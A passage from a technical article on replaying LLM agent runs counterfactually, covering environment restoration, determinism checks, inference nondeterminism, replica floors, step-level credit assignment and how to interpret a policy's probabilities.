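In one of their examples, an agent edited the right piece of code but misspelled an error message, and the tests failed. From the restored copy, it made a slightly different edit with the correct message and passed, so the original edit received a credit of $0 - 1 = -1$. Li and colleagues caution that a single pair of continuations doesn't show that the step caused the result, because the model also chose all its later actions afresh. In the terms of the previous section, the replay is distributional on the agent's side. For a step chosen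 in advance in a deterministic environment, the average credit for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{b \neq a}\,[\,Q(s,b)\,],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the chance of eventual success after taking $a$ in $s$, and the average is over the alternatives the model might have chosen.

A model trained this way solved 41.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, compared with 36.7% for a model trained with the usual method for the same 40 hours on the same machine. Both figures are averages over three training runs. The gain depends on restoring the environment quickly. When Li and colleagues quadrupled the time needed for restoring and replaying in a smaller experiment, the advantage disappeared.

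The environment also has to be deterministic. To check this, Li and colleagues ran the official solution to each candidate task three times in separate copies, with different random seeds and the tests in shuffled order. They kept a task only if every test gave the same result all three times. This removed 6.8% of the candidates from one collection and 9.4% from another, leaving 3,472 tasks. In the first collection, the most common causes of removal were tests that depended on the order in which a program listed items, on built-in randomness, or on the computer's time zone.

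Three runs can miss unreliable tests. If a task's tests fail one time in ten for reasons unrelated to the code, the three runs agree with probability $0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 0.73$, so the task will probably pass the filter. The filter also runs only the official solution, while a replay may execute code that no official solution contains.

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also re-executes past runs, but it reuses the agent's recorded actions to find which steps of a successful run were unnecessary. It removes a step, along with any later steps that are impossible without it, and carries out the remaining actions in the environment. If the task still succeeds, the removed steps were redundant.

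The method needs an environment that can restart the same task, report whether each action is possible, and check whether the task succeeded. It also works only for steps that change the environment. Suppose an agent reads a recipe and then cooks the dish. If the investigator deletes the reading step and re-executes the rest, the dish still turns out well, because the recorded cooking actions already reflect what the agent read. The replay can't show whether the agent needed the recipe, because the agent makes no decisions during the replay. Wen and colleagues therefore count all information-gathering steps as necessary by default.

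Even when a step changes the environment, the task failing without it doesn't prove that the step was needed. In an example from Wen and colleagues, an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. If an investigator deletes only the return, the agent is still in the bathroom and the task fails, even though the whole detour was unnecessary. They reduce this problem by testing the steps in order and removing dependent steps together.

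They used the results to train agents in a text-based simulated household and a simulated online shop. In the household, agents built on a small language model completed 92.2% of tasks, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method. Both environments suit the procedure, but on a real shopping site, a shortened run might fail because the item had sold out in the meantime, and the method would then label a redundant step as necessary.

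A restored copy also includes only what the investigator was able to copy. Resetting a project folder doesn't unsend an email. Every new branch can also cause side effects, so if the investigator forgets to isolate a payment tool, one original run and four branches could charge a customer five times. Investigators usually replace such tools with stand-ins that imitate sending the email or taking the payment, which means the replay relies on a simulator for that part of the environment.

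### How small mismatches add up

Even a good copy may occasionally respond differently from the original. Suppose each response independently matches what the original environment would have returned with probability 0.98. The probability that all fifty responses in a run match is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36 .$$

For a 90% chance that the whole run matches, each response would need to match with a probability of about 0.998.

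The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that mismatches are independent. If they all come from a server fault that spoils 2% of runs from start to finish, the other 98% match at every step. If they are instead spread so that every run contains exactly one, no run matches fully. Both cases have a match rate of 0.98 per response, so the chance of a fully matching run could be anything from 0 to 0.98 at that rate. An investigator has to measure agreement over whole runs to find the actual chance.

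A mismatch may also be harmless, as it was for the script in an earlier section that retried failed tool calls until they worked, or it may lead the agent to take a different action. After that, the original run has no corresponding response to compare with, so counting further matches means little.

Li and colleagues tested how well their training method tolerates imperfect replay. They replaced the outputs of some replayed steps with outputs drawn from repeated runs, and trained a model at each noise level.

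| Share of replayed steps with a redrawn output | One continuation per selected step | Average of two continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.2% solved | 36.6% solved |
| 5% | 35.6% solved | 36.0% solved |
| 10% | 34.8% solved | 35.4% solved |

The usual training method solved 33.4% with the same computing budget. Counterfactual Rollout Replay stayed ahead at every noise level, but 10% noise cut its lead from 2.8 points to 1.4 with one continuation per step, and from 3.2 points to 2.0 with two. The test was fairly mild, because redrawn outputs may often have matched the ones they replaced on tasks that had already passed the consistency filter. Each figure also comes from a single training run, and repeated runs in the main experiment had standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8 points. The second continuation helped about as much without noise as with it, so it is hard to tell how much of its benefit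 came from correcting replay errors.

Li and colleagues warn that averaging more continuations does not remove a systematic shift. Suppose two actions each lead to success half the time, but restored copies run slowly, so one in ten replays that should succeed times out. The alternative action then succeeds in 45% of replays. The original action's score comes from the original run, which had no such delay, so that action appears better by 5 percentage points on average. Noise largely hides this error when there is one continuation per step, but a thousand continuations give a precise estimate that still contains it.

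The error in this example occurs because only one side of the comparison uses the restored copy. Meng and colleagues avoided this in the experiments described earlier by restoring a snapshot for both actions. If a delay then lowers both success rates equally, it cancels out of the difference, but a delay that affects long runs more than short ones does not cancel out.

### Trying again on the live environment

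When nobody can copy the environment, the investigator can return to the real one. The replay then tests what the action does now, which may be just what someone deciding how to use the agent next week wants to know. It is poor evidence of what would have happened last week, partly because the first run changed the environment. The seller remembers the low offer, a hotel has one room fewer because the agent booked it, and a website that identified the agent as a bot may show it a CAPTCHA on its next visit.

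Websites also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose one agent completes 70% of a set of online tasks in January and another completes 60% in June. The second agent may be worse, or some of the tasks may have become harder or impossible because the sites moved buttons, removed products or added login pages. Running both agents in June, alternating between them, would distinguish between these explanations, but it wouldn't show how the second agent would have performed in January.

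Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, found that comparable runs are hard to obtain on live websites. They studied a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it browsed. At every step the model received a list of the page's available actions, and in 32.6% of 2,071 actions it chose something not on the list, such as a search box the page didn't have. To find the cause inside the model, they wanted to copy internal values from a run with a valid action into a run with an invented one. This technique, activation patching, requires two runs that match except in one respect.

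The recorded runs contained no such pairs, because the valid and invented actions came from different websites, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues therefore tried to make pairs by taking runs that began with a valid action, removing that action from the list, and running the model again. The model invented an action in only 38% of these cases. By the next step, it chose the same action in the original and altered runs in 28% of pairs, and the word overlap between the two runs' pages was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that one can rarely build clean counterfactuals for agents in realistic settings.

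The runs also diverged abruptly, at the first changed action. Two steps later, their pages had become somewhat more alike, with word overlap rising to 0.67, but the share of matching actions was still 27%. The comparison doesn't include reruns with nothing removed, so some of the difference may come from changes in the websites or from the model's own sampling. Removing the chosen action is also a large change, since it forces the agent to do something else. Runs might stay comparable for longer with a milder change, or with an agent that is better at finding its way back to the task.

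### When the environment does not wait

The interaction loop in the first section proceeds in turns. The agent can take a second or an hour to choose an action, and the environment's response is the same. Auctions, traffic and conversations with people don't work like that. If $d_k$ is the time the agent takes to choose its action at step $k$, the environment's response has the probability

$$e(o_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k, d_0, \dots, d_k),$$

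and a log of actions and observations without times leaves out part of the conditions.

Suppose an auction closes in 30 seconds. In the factual run, an agent thinks for 20 seconds, bids too little and loses. The investigator replaces its model with a newer one that finds the winning bid but takes 40 seconds. The newer model wins in a test environment that pauses while the agent thinks, but it would have missed the deadline in the real auction. The paused test therefore shows that the newer model makes a better decision given enough time, not that it would have won that auction. The investigator could also submit the newer model's bid after the original 20 seconds, but that would test a model that thinks twice as fast as the real one.

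The agent's speed depends on the hardware and on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. When replaying a particular run, the investigator can reuse the recorded delays up to the first different action. After that there are no recorded delays to use, so the investigator has to measure the distribution of the agent's delays and sample from it, or let the agent run in real time on hardware like the original.

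Timing can matter even where an environment appears to wait. The environment that Li and colleagues use stops a command after 60 seconds by default. A command that takes 55 seconds on an otherwise idle machine could finish in the original run but fail in a replay that shares the machine with several other branches. Pausing can also cause problems. If an investigator freezes a copy of the agent's computer for an hour while working through alternatives, the clocks on outside servers keep running, so a 15-minute login will have expired when the replay resumes.

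### Simulating only what the action changes

A simulator can respond to any action, at any speed, without contacting real people. But its responses depend on assumptions that someone wrote into it or that it learned from data. A language model playing the bicycle seller might accept $500 immediately because it has no other buyers to consider, or because its training made it agreeable. If the agent runs on the same base model, the two may also reach agreement more easily than strangers would. These errors are harder to notice than those of a recording, because a simulated reply usually fits the conversation.

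An ordinary simulator also discards what the investigator knows about the run that took place. The evening sale shows that the seller was willing to accept $450, which is strong evidence about how she would have answered an offer of $500 that morning. Kim and colleagues use observed outcomes in a similar way in counterfactual world models. A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A counterfactual world model also receives an observed transition (an earlier state, the action taken there and what followed) and predicts what a different action would have led to under the same environmental randomness. They compare using a world model to generating something new, and using a counterfactual world model to editing something that already exists.

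The researchers describe two ways to build such a model. If a simulator can run two actions with the same random events, the model can learn from the pairs of outcomes. If only ordinary recordings are available, the researchers train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a predicted image. They run it backward from the observed image to find noise that would have produced that image, then forward from that noise with a different action.

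They tried the second approach on the browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti. An ordinary world model added new obstacles when predicting what would follow a jump. The counterfactual model kept the observed obstacles much closer to where they were, with an average error of 2.34 in the obstacle region, against 9.57 for the ordinary model. Agents trained with the counterfactual model's predictions hit 3.8% of obstacles, against 7.9% for agents trained with the ordinary model. Both hit rates are averages over fifteen training runs, and the ordinary model's results varied widely between runs.

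The training method compares the reward $G$ that followed an action with a baseline $b$, the average reward in the counterfactual runs, and makes the action more likely if $G$ is higher. An unbiased estimate is one that is right on average. If $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $x$, the method estimates the best direction in which to change the policy by averaging $(G - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid x)$, where $\nabla$ is the rate of change with respect to the policy's adjustable settings. Subtracting $b$ does no harm on average if, once the state is known, $b$ is independent of the action the agent took:

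$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,b\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid x) \mid x\,\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[\,b \mid x\,]\;\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid x) = 0,$$

because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. Kim and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased under the following conditions:

- All the noise terms are independent of one another, across steps and between the agent and the environment. The buying agent's cache violates this, because its contents are correlated with the stock.
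- The distribution of the noise doesn't depend on the agent's policy. This fails if other drivers or customers learn how the agent behaves and adjust to it.
- The counterfactual predictions have exactly the right probabilities, and the agent's own choices in each counterfactual run use fresh randomness.

A learned model won't meet the last condition exactly. Kim and colleagues show that the resulting bias for each group of runs is at most the model's average error in predicting the reward times a bound on the size of $\nabla \log \pi$.

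Any structural causal model with the correct transition probabilities gives an unbiased estimate, even if it misrepresents how chance works in the actual environment. Some models give less noisy estimates than others. They can also predict different outcomes for a particular run, but this doesn't bias the training, which needs only the average effect of an action. The proof therefore doesn't show that a model's prediction for any single run is correct.

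A correct answer about one run can mislead about future runs. In one test problem, the agent sees a number, picks a number, and a random error with mean zero is added to its pick. It loses the square of the distance between the result and the number it saw. Suppose it sees 3, picks 1, and the error happens to be 2. The result is 3, so it loses nothing. Had it picked 3, the same error would have given 5, and it would have lost 4. Picking 1 was therefore better by 4 in this run, although picking 3 is better by 4 on average over many runs, because the errors average out. Someone explaining the run needs the single-run comparison, while someone training the agent needs the average.

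Observed outcomes also help less as the new run moves further from the old one. In the dinosaur game, the recording remains informative after the jump because the obstacles arrive in the same way whatever the player does. In the bicycle example, the evening sale makes it likely that the seller would have accepted $500, but the log contains little evidence about whether she would then have handed the bicycle over on time or asked for cash, because the agent never bought anything from her in the factual run.

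## Checking a replay against the original run

A replay can go wrong in any of the ways described so far without raising an error. The simplest way to catch this is to replay the run with nothing changed, because the investigator then knows what should happen. The checks go in this order:

1. Restore the state at the chosen step and let the run continue with nothing changed.
2. Compare the result with the original run. Comparing restored copies only with one another is not enough, because they can all share one error, as they did in the snapshot experiment.
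3. Repeat the unchanged replay and measure how often the repeats disagree. This rate is the replica floor.
4. Only then change something, and see whether the effect exceeds what unchanged replays produce by themselves.

How closely the replay must match the original depends on the claim. For a pathwise claim, such as "this payment would have failed at Provider B", Pakhomov and Nijkamp require the restored run to match the original bit for bit when a fixed script chooses the actions and the random events are the same. For a distributional claim, such as "from here the agent succeeds 60% of the time", restored and live runs need only have the same distribution of outcomes. No finite number of runs can prove two distributions are equal, so the investigator chooses a measure and an acceptable margin in advance, then shows that the difference falls within that margin.

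The distributional standard can take far more runs to check than exact replay, even though it sounds easier to meet. One mismatch refutes exact replay, but one successful original run is compatible with almost any success rate. The investigator therefore needs repeated runs from both the live state and the restored one, and has to make the live runs while that state still exists. If the success rate is near one half, reducing the 95% margin of error on the difference in success rates to 10 percentage points takes about 190 runs from each state.

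### What has to match

Two runs can reach the same decision but use different tools along the way. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on invented financial cases and compared their final decisions, the set of tools they used and the order in which they used them. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data-quality problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same set of tools in only 56% and the same order in 26%. In three cases from another task, a different model used the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions.

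In one of the data-quality cases, a record contained a negative trade price. All three runs ended with the decision to quarantine the record, but only one also called the tool that escalates a problem to a person. An investigator comparing only the decisions would have missed this difference. The decisions may have agreed partly because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not find a decision in the model's output.

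Agreement rates also depend on the number of repeats. If one run in ten gives the opposite result, as with the unreliable tests in the previous section, all three runs agree 73% of the time, but all eight agree only 43%. Khatchadourian ran some models three times per case and others eight, so the models' rates are not directly comparable.

Liu and Lu (2026) show in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* how much the choice of comparison affects which runs pass. They took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated world of apps, and re-executed the agent's recorded code without calling a language model. In one condition they used the declared random seed in the ordinary way, and in the other they also reset the random number generator to that seed before every recorded step. A run passed if two re-executions both matched the record.

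| What had to match the record | Runs that passed, of 71, with ordinary seeding | Runs that passed, of 71, with the seed reset at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

The remaining run did not finish within the time limit, so its final state is unknown. Under ordinary seeding, most of the runs that failed the strictest check failed because a login token's expiry time printed differently, and nearly all of those runs ended with the right database. This difference hardly matters when re-executing fixed code, but a live agent would have read the changed text and might have acted on it.

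Even the strictest check did not cover the state of the random number generators. Liu and Lu took one run that had passed this check under both conditions, with identical database contents at the end, and made one more call in each copy, requesting a password reset for the same address. Both copies reported success in the same words but stored different data, because their generators were at different positions. Setting the generators to the same position removed the difference.

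The two copies also differed in a way that could affect an agent. The agent had logged in 20 times, receiving 20 different login tokens under ordinary seeding but the same token each time when the seed was reset. When Liu and Lu logged out and then tried the first token, it still worked in the copy with ordinary seeding but not in the other. A check of everything up to step 65 can therefore miss a difference that appears at step 66.

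### Why identical requests get different answers

An unchanged replay of a language model agent can differ from the original run even when the environment is reproduced perfectly and the sampler always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this to how servers group requests.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the rounding. Adding $0.1$ to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding $0.1$ gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. The graphics processor programs that do this, called kernels, divide the work differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests they process together. The batch size depends on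 how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no single user controls the whole set.

Thinking Machines sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and received 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, however, the faster of two batch-invariant versions took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

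Other users' requests are therefore another influence on the agent that its history doesn't record. An investigator who runs the model can remove this influence by using suitable kernels or, as Shah observed, by running a local model with a fixed seed and one request at a time. A customer of a commercial service usually can't do either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept that exact replay may be unavailable for such models, which leaves only distributional claims.

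When an unchanged replay differs from the original record, an investigator shouldn't join the end of the replay to the beginning of the original run. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) reports that one episode in a set of 192 simulated episodes broke off partway. The researchers replayed it with the same model, prompts and seeds, but the replay differed from the part that the original had completed. They kept the replay as a complete run, because splicing the two would have combined parts of different histories.

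### Measuring the replica floor

While a language model writes, the software running it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid computing them again. An investigator who wants to go back to the 200th token can resume from those stored results, or can discard them and feed in the first 199 tokens as new text. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they round differently on a real processor because the software processes new text in large pieces and generates text one token at a time.

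Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much this matters for studies that try to find which token made an answer right or wrong. Those studies generally feed the text in again and assume that this restores the model's state. Matteson had models solve grade-school math problems and looked at tokens where the model had been nearly undecided between two options. At each one, the model continued $K$ times from the token it had chosen and $K$ times from the runner-up. The credit for the chosen token is the difference in success:

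$$\hat{A} = \frac{\text{right answers after the chosen token}}{K} - \frac{\text{right answers after the runner-up}}{K}.$$

Matteson computed every credit in three passes, with the same random seeds each time:

1. Resume from the stored results.
2. Send the identical batch of requests again, with the stored results still in place.
3. Clear the stored results, feed in the text again, and send the same requests.

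Two credits disagree unless both are positive, both are negative or both are zero. The replica floor is the rate at which the second pass disagrees with the first. The third pass contains this noise too, so only its disagreement above the floor is evidence against feeding the text in again.

| Model and setting | Disagreement after feeding the text in again | Disagreement between identical passes (replica floor) |
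|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, $K = 4$ | 33.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, $K = 8$ | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, $K = 16$ | 36.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one continuation using the most probable tokens | 40.2% | 13.8% |
| A Qwen model given further reinforcement learning, $K = 4$ | 35.4% | 9.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, $K = 4$ | 48.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with batch-invariant kernels, $K = 4$ | 0% | 0% |

With ordinary kernels, feeding the text in again produced disagreement 14 to 28 percentage points above the floor. These rates exclude tokens whose credit was zero in every pass. This exclusion somewhat favors resuming, because a token whose credit became nonzero only in the third pass still counts as a disagreement. When Matteson counted only tokens with nonzero credit in the first pass, disagreement was 7 to 21 points above the floor.

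Most of the disagreements were credits moving to or from zero, which one changed answer can cause because it shifts a credit by 0.25 at $K = 4$. Credits switched between positive and negative in at most about 6% of the comparisons. In the main setting the average error was −0.011 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.006), which is consistent with an average of zero. A study that reports only averages over many tokens should be largely unaffected by these errors.

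A replay can preserve the average credit and still change which tokens a study selects. Suppose a study keeps every token with a credit of at least 0.5, and two tokens have credits of 0.5 and 0.25. If the replay lowers the first by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25, the average stays the same but the study keeps the wrong token. Matteson applied this threshold, ignoring the sign of the credit, and measured the overlap between selected sets as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either. Feeding the text in again gave overlaps with the first pass of 0.34 to 0.90, depending on the setting, while the identical second pass gave 0.63 to 0.96.

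The run with batch-invariant kernels covered 395 tokens from ten problems, and all three passes were identical in everything Matteson recorded. This is good evidence that rounding caused the disagreement, since a mistake in the experiment's code would probably still have made the passes differ.

Identical requests with identical seeds, sent seconds apart, disagreed on 9% to 23% of the credits, so one estimate at a nearly undecided token is unreliable however the investigator restores the model. These rates apply to such tokens on one kind of problem and one type of processor. Matteson never compared two passes that both fed the text in again, so the noise within that method is unknown. Feeding in text also changed how the server grouped its requests, and the experiment didn't separate this effect from that of the recomputation. Matteson develops software for saving a model's state, which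 these results would favor, although the paper's first recommendation is to use batch-invariant kernels, which other people made.

Identical replays can differ even more often when a model controls a robot. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tests systems that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. Repeating the identical instruction changed whether the task succeeded in 54 of 202 cases (26.7%), and in 28.2% of cases when the whole experiment was repeated. In the first experiment, 30 of the changes went in one direction and 24 in the other, so the overall success rate moved by only about 3 points. Such a replay might be good enough for estimating how often the system succeeds, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular attempt would have succeeded.

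The same researchers also changed a single byte of the instruction. This altered slightly fewer outcomes than repeating the instruction exactly, so they detected no effect above the floor. Without the identical repeats, they could have concluded that the system was very sensitive to wording. In a smaller follow-up, a few fragile cases accounted for most of the floor, so an average floor can be too low for some runs and too high for others.

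### Changing one step

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, resamples the model's decision at each step in turn. But resampling one step also resamples every later step, which makes early steps look responsible for later mistakes. Suppose a run has three steps, only the second matters, the agent gets it wrong half the time, and the original run failed. Resampling from the first step would then succeed half the time, as often as resampling from the second, even though the first step had no effect on the outcome.

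| Where the agent starts deciding again | Chance that the run still fails |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.5 |
| Step 2 | 0.5 |
| Step 3 | 1 |

Redrawing step 1 makes half the failed runs succeed, even though step 1 is irrelevant, because the agent then gets a second try at step 2. The decisive step therefore can't be identified from the size of the effect. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which redrawing has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero, which is step 2 in this example.

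The rule depends on having enough reruns. If reruns from a later step succeed one time in ten, 20 reruns from that step will all fail about 12% of the time, and the rule will then point to an earlier step. The step it finds is also the last chance to save the run, which may come well after the original mistake. An agent that misreads a policy at step 2 may still have a good chance of noticing at step 6.

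When a failure needs two mistakes together, no single step is fully responsible for it. Shah tested a model in which the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each does so with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Redrawing both steps lowers the chance of failure from 1 to $0.3^2 = 0.09$, a total effect of 0.91. Redrawing from the earlier step has the same effect, because it redraws the later one too. Redrawing only the later step has an effect of 0.7, so the effects measured for the two steps add up to 1.61, far more than the total.

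Shah instead uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit. It averages the effect of holding a step at its original action over all the ways of holding or redrawing the others. For each of the two steps this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - 0.3) + (0.3 - 0.09)\bigr] = 0.455,$$

and Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for an irrelevant third step.

Shah's tests on small synthetic models show that the calculations work when the causal structure is known. The demonstrations with agents used mocked tools that return reproducible results, and the method does not cover tools with real side effects. The software can report how often a replayed model repeats its recorded action, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the paper does not give this rate.

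Canale and Soulis include the comparison with unchanged replays in their scoring. In ReplayRCA, a language model reads a failed run from their simulated retailer and proposes one replacement action at one step. After the byte-for-byte check described in the first section, the software runs five replays in which it carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. As a placebo, it runs five more with the agent's original action at the same step. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

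The byte-for-byte check is stronger evidence here than it would be in AppWorld because the simulated retailer is deterministic. The placebo controls for the agent's randomness.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. With the best model's replacements, 55.8% of continuations succeeded, compared with 4.5% with placebos at the same steps. The model's score is the difference, 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

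They also replayed the agent's original action at randomly chosen steps, and the agent succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. A benchmark that counted every recovery as a repair would have given a substantial score for changing nothing. After subtracting a separate set of placebos, the score was −0.6, which is what chance would produce. Recovery was much more common from random steps than from the steps the best model chose, so the placebo has to start from the same step as the change.

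A placebo can also help distinguish a harmful correction from one that merely fails to help. In one failed run, a model proposed changing a refund from 2.66 to 12.26 euros. None of the five continuations with the corrected refund succeeded, while three of the five placebo continuations, which kept the agent's original refund, did. The correction probably made things worse, though five continuations on each side are too few to be sure.

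The score measures whether an action repairs a run, not where the error began. If an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can earn a full score. All the results come from one simulated business, and a single agent produced 41 of the 62 failures.

### How many checks are enough

After Pakhomov and Nijkamp added the missing random-stream position to their snapshots, none of 24 restored states departed from the live run. That sounds conclusive, but 24 checks can easily miss an occasional mismatch. If the true mismatch rate is $r$ and the checks are independent, the chance of seeing no mismatch is $(1-r)^{24}$. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 0.05:

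$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.117.$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 12%, so a study that relied on 100 such restorations might contain a dozen bad ones. The investigator needs 59 checks without a mismatch to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. When no check finds a mismatch, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of checks.

This calculation assumes that the checks resemble the later replays and that mismatches occur independently. The 24 states came from six task domains, and if states in the same domain tend to fail together, they provide less evidence than 24 unrelated ones. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp had identified and repaired the fault that made the earlier snapshots fail, which is a reason for confidence beyond the count itself.

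### Where the checks stop working

Every check in this section needs a saved state to restore and a reference run to compare with the replay. A sandbox, an isolated test environment whose state the investigator can save, provides both, so the checks can certify the replay to a stated level of confidence. This certification applies only to the sandbox. For example, an exact replay of a simulated shop shows what would have happened in that simulation, but not whether real customers would have behaved the same way.

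Nobody can certify a replay in a live environment that was not captured. The investigator can repeat the recorded actions and compare the responses with the log, and a mismatch will show that something has changed. A match is much weaker evidence, because the response to a different action may depend on things that the recorded actions never touched, as happened with the login tokens in AppWorld. More repeats don't help, since they measure only how consistent the environment is now. If the agent offers $500 for the bicycle ten times this week, the seller may well reply each time that it is gone. The replica floor would be zero, but the investigator would still not know what she would have answered on the morning when she had the bicycle.

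## What a policy's probabilities mean when a run happens only once

Suppose an investigator writes that the agent in the bicycle sale, after reading the listing, offers $400 with probability 0.7. The agent made only one offer, on a morning that can't be repeated. The investigator's claim could mean several things, some of which depend on replaying that morning.

### Three readings of one number

The probability $\lambda(a \mid h)$ that a policy gives action $a$ after history $h$ may mean how often the agent would take $a$ if someone reran it from that point. It may instead mean how often this agent or similar agents take $a$ on other occasions with the same history, or how confident an observer with particular information should be that $a$ comes next.

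These readings differ in the case of the buying agent, which buys when its cache shows the item in stock. In the factual run, the cache showed the item in stock, and the cache is right nine times in ten.

| Reading | What it refers to here | Probability that the agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency over replays | Reruns that restore the cache and the stock | 1 |
| Frequency over occasions | All the times the agent has faced this choice | 0.5 |
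| An observer's uncertainty | A shop assistant who sees the item on the shelf but not the agent's cache | 0.9 |

All three numbers are right, and the agent's visible history is the same in every row.

Interpreting a policy's probabilities as frequencies across replays requires a state to restart from and a rule for which chance events repeat. Without both, there is no definite set of reruns in which to count outcomes. If Buchak is right about the rollback argument, even a perfect restart might not give a frequency for the actions of people in an open environment.

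This reading is more plausible for a single step of a language-model agent. An investigator who has the same model and the exact input can recompute its token probabilities, whatever has happened to the bicycle. For a similar reason, Farzaneh and colleagues model the agent separately from the phone network, using a mechanism for choosing actions that describes how the agent really operates. But the probability of a whole course of events, such as an hour of haggling followed by a payment, also depends on the seller's replies, which no program computed.

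Measuring a frequency over occasions that actually happened requires no replay. It does require enough occasions, and someone has to decide which ones count as similar.

A probability can always be read as an observer's uncertainty, but that uncertainty depends on what the observer knows. Two people can give different numbers for the same purchase without either making a mistake, so "the probability that the agent buys" is incomplete unless the information behind it is stated. The numbers can still be tested. If an observer assigns 0.9 to each of a hundred purchases, about ninety should happen. This test counts successes across different cases, so someone must also decide which cases to group together.

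### Which cases count as similar

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 purchases and asked its user for confirmation before 30% of them. It asked before 10% of its purchases from one particular shop and before 60% of its purchases after midnight. These frequencies give different answers to how likely it was to ask before buying from that shop at one in the morning. There may be only two purchases with both features, and narrowing the class further by item and price leaves only the run in question, where the frequency is either 0 or 1.

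The reference class for $\lambda(a \mid h)$ is all occasions with history $h$. For a language-model agent, this class is usually too small to give a frequency, because long histories rarely repeat. It can also be too broad, because occasions with the same history can have different hidden states.

The other readings share this problem with frequencies over occasions. An investigator who chooses what to restore also chooses which reruns count, and the success rates of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 in the first section are frequencies in three different classes of rerun. An observer has to decide which evidence bears on the case. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, compares this with the "total evidence" problem in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work. Intuitively, all the relevant evidence fixes the right class, but it is unclear how to tell what is relevant without already relying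 on probabilities.

Part of the puzzle goes away if every probability is conditional on something. "0.1, given this shop" and "0.6, given this hour" can both be true, and neither has to be the real probability. Researchers running a replay can likewise state what they restored and report their result as conditional on that. But knowing both conditional probabilities doesn't settle which one to act on when the purchase comes from that shop at that hour.

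Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish estimating one individual probability from predicting many at once, and argue that scale helps. Scale might help because someone who predicts thousands of purchases can check whether the predictions are right on average for the shop, for the hours after midnight and for every other group with enough members, and can correct them where they are not. This is useful for monitoring many agents, but less so for explaining one failed run that resembles nothing else in the logs.

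### Splitting a run into agent and environment

The first section wrote the probability of a run as a product of factors for the agent and factors for the environment. Coupling between the two does not make such a product impossible. The chain rule of probability splits any joint distribution this way:

$$P(a, o) = P(a)\,P(o \mid a).$$

The buying agent buys with probability 0.5 and succeeds after a purchase with probability 0.9, so it buys and succeeds in 45% of runs.

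What can fail is the assumption that one factor stays the same when someone changes the other. Suppose an investigator replaces the buying agent with one that always buys, keeps the factor of 0.9, and predicts that the new agent will succeed nine times in ten. It will succeed half the time. In the old logs, a purchase was a sign that the item was in stock, and purchases by the new agent are not. Writing $\mathrm{do}(\text{buy})$ for a purchase that someone forces by intervention, and $S = 1$ for an item in stock,

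$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{buy}) = P(S = 1 \mid \text{buy}) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{success} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{buy})) = P(S = 1) = 0.5 .$$

The problem can arise even when the policy doesn't change. Each of the following agents buys half the time, so they all have the same policy when the policy depends only on the visible history.

| When the agent buys | Chance of buying | Chance of success after buying |
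|---|---|---|
| When its cache shows stock | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| When its own coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| When its cache shows no stock | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The shop works the same way in all three cases, but the "environment factor" in the last column ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. This is because the factor also depends on how the agent's choice relates to something the history leaves out.

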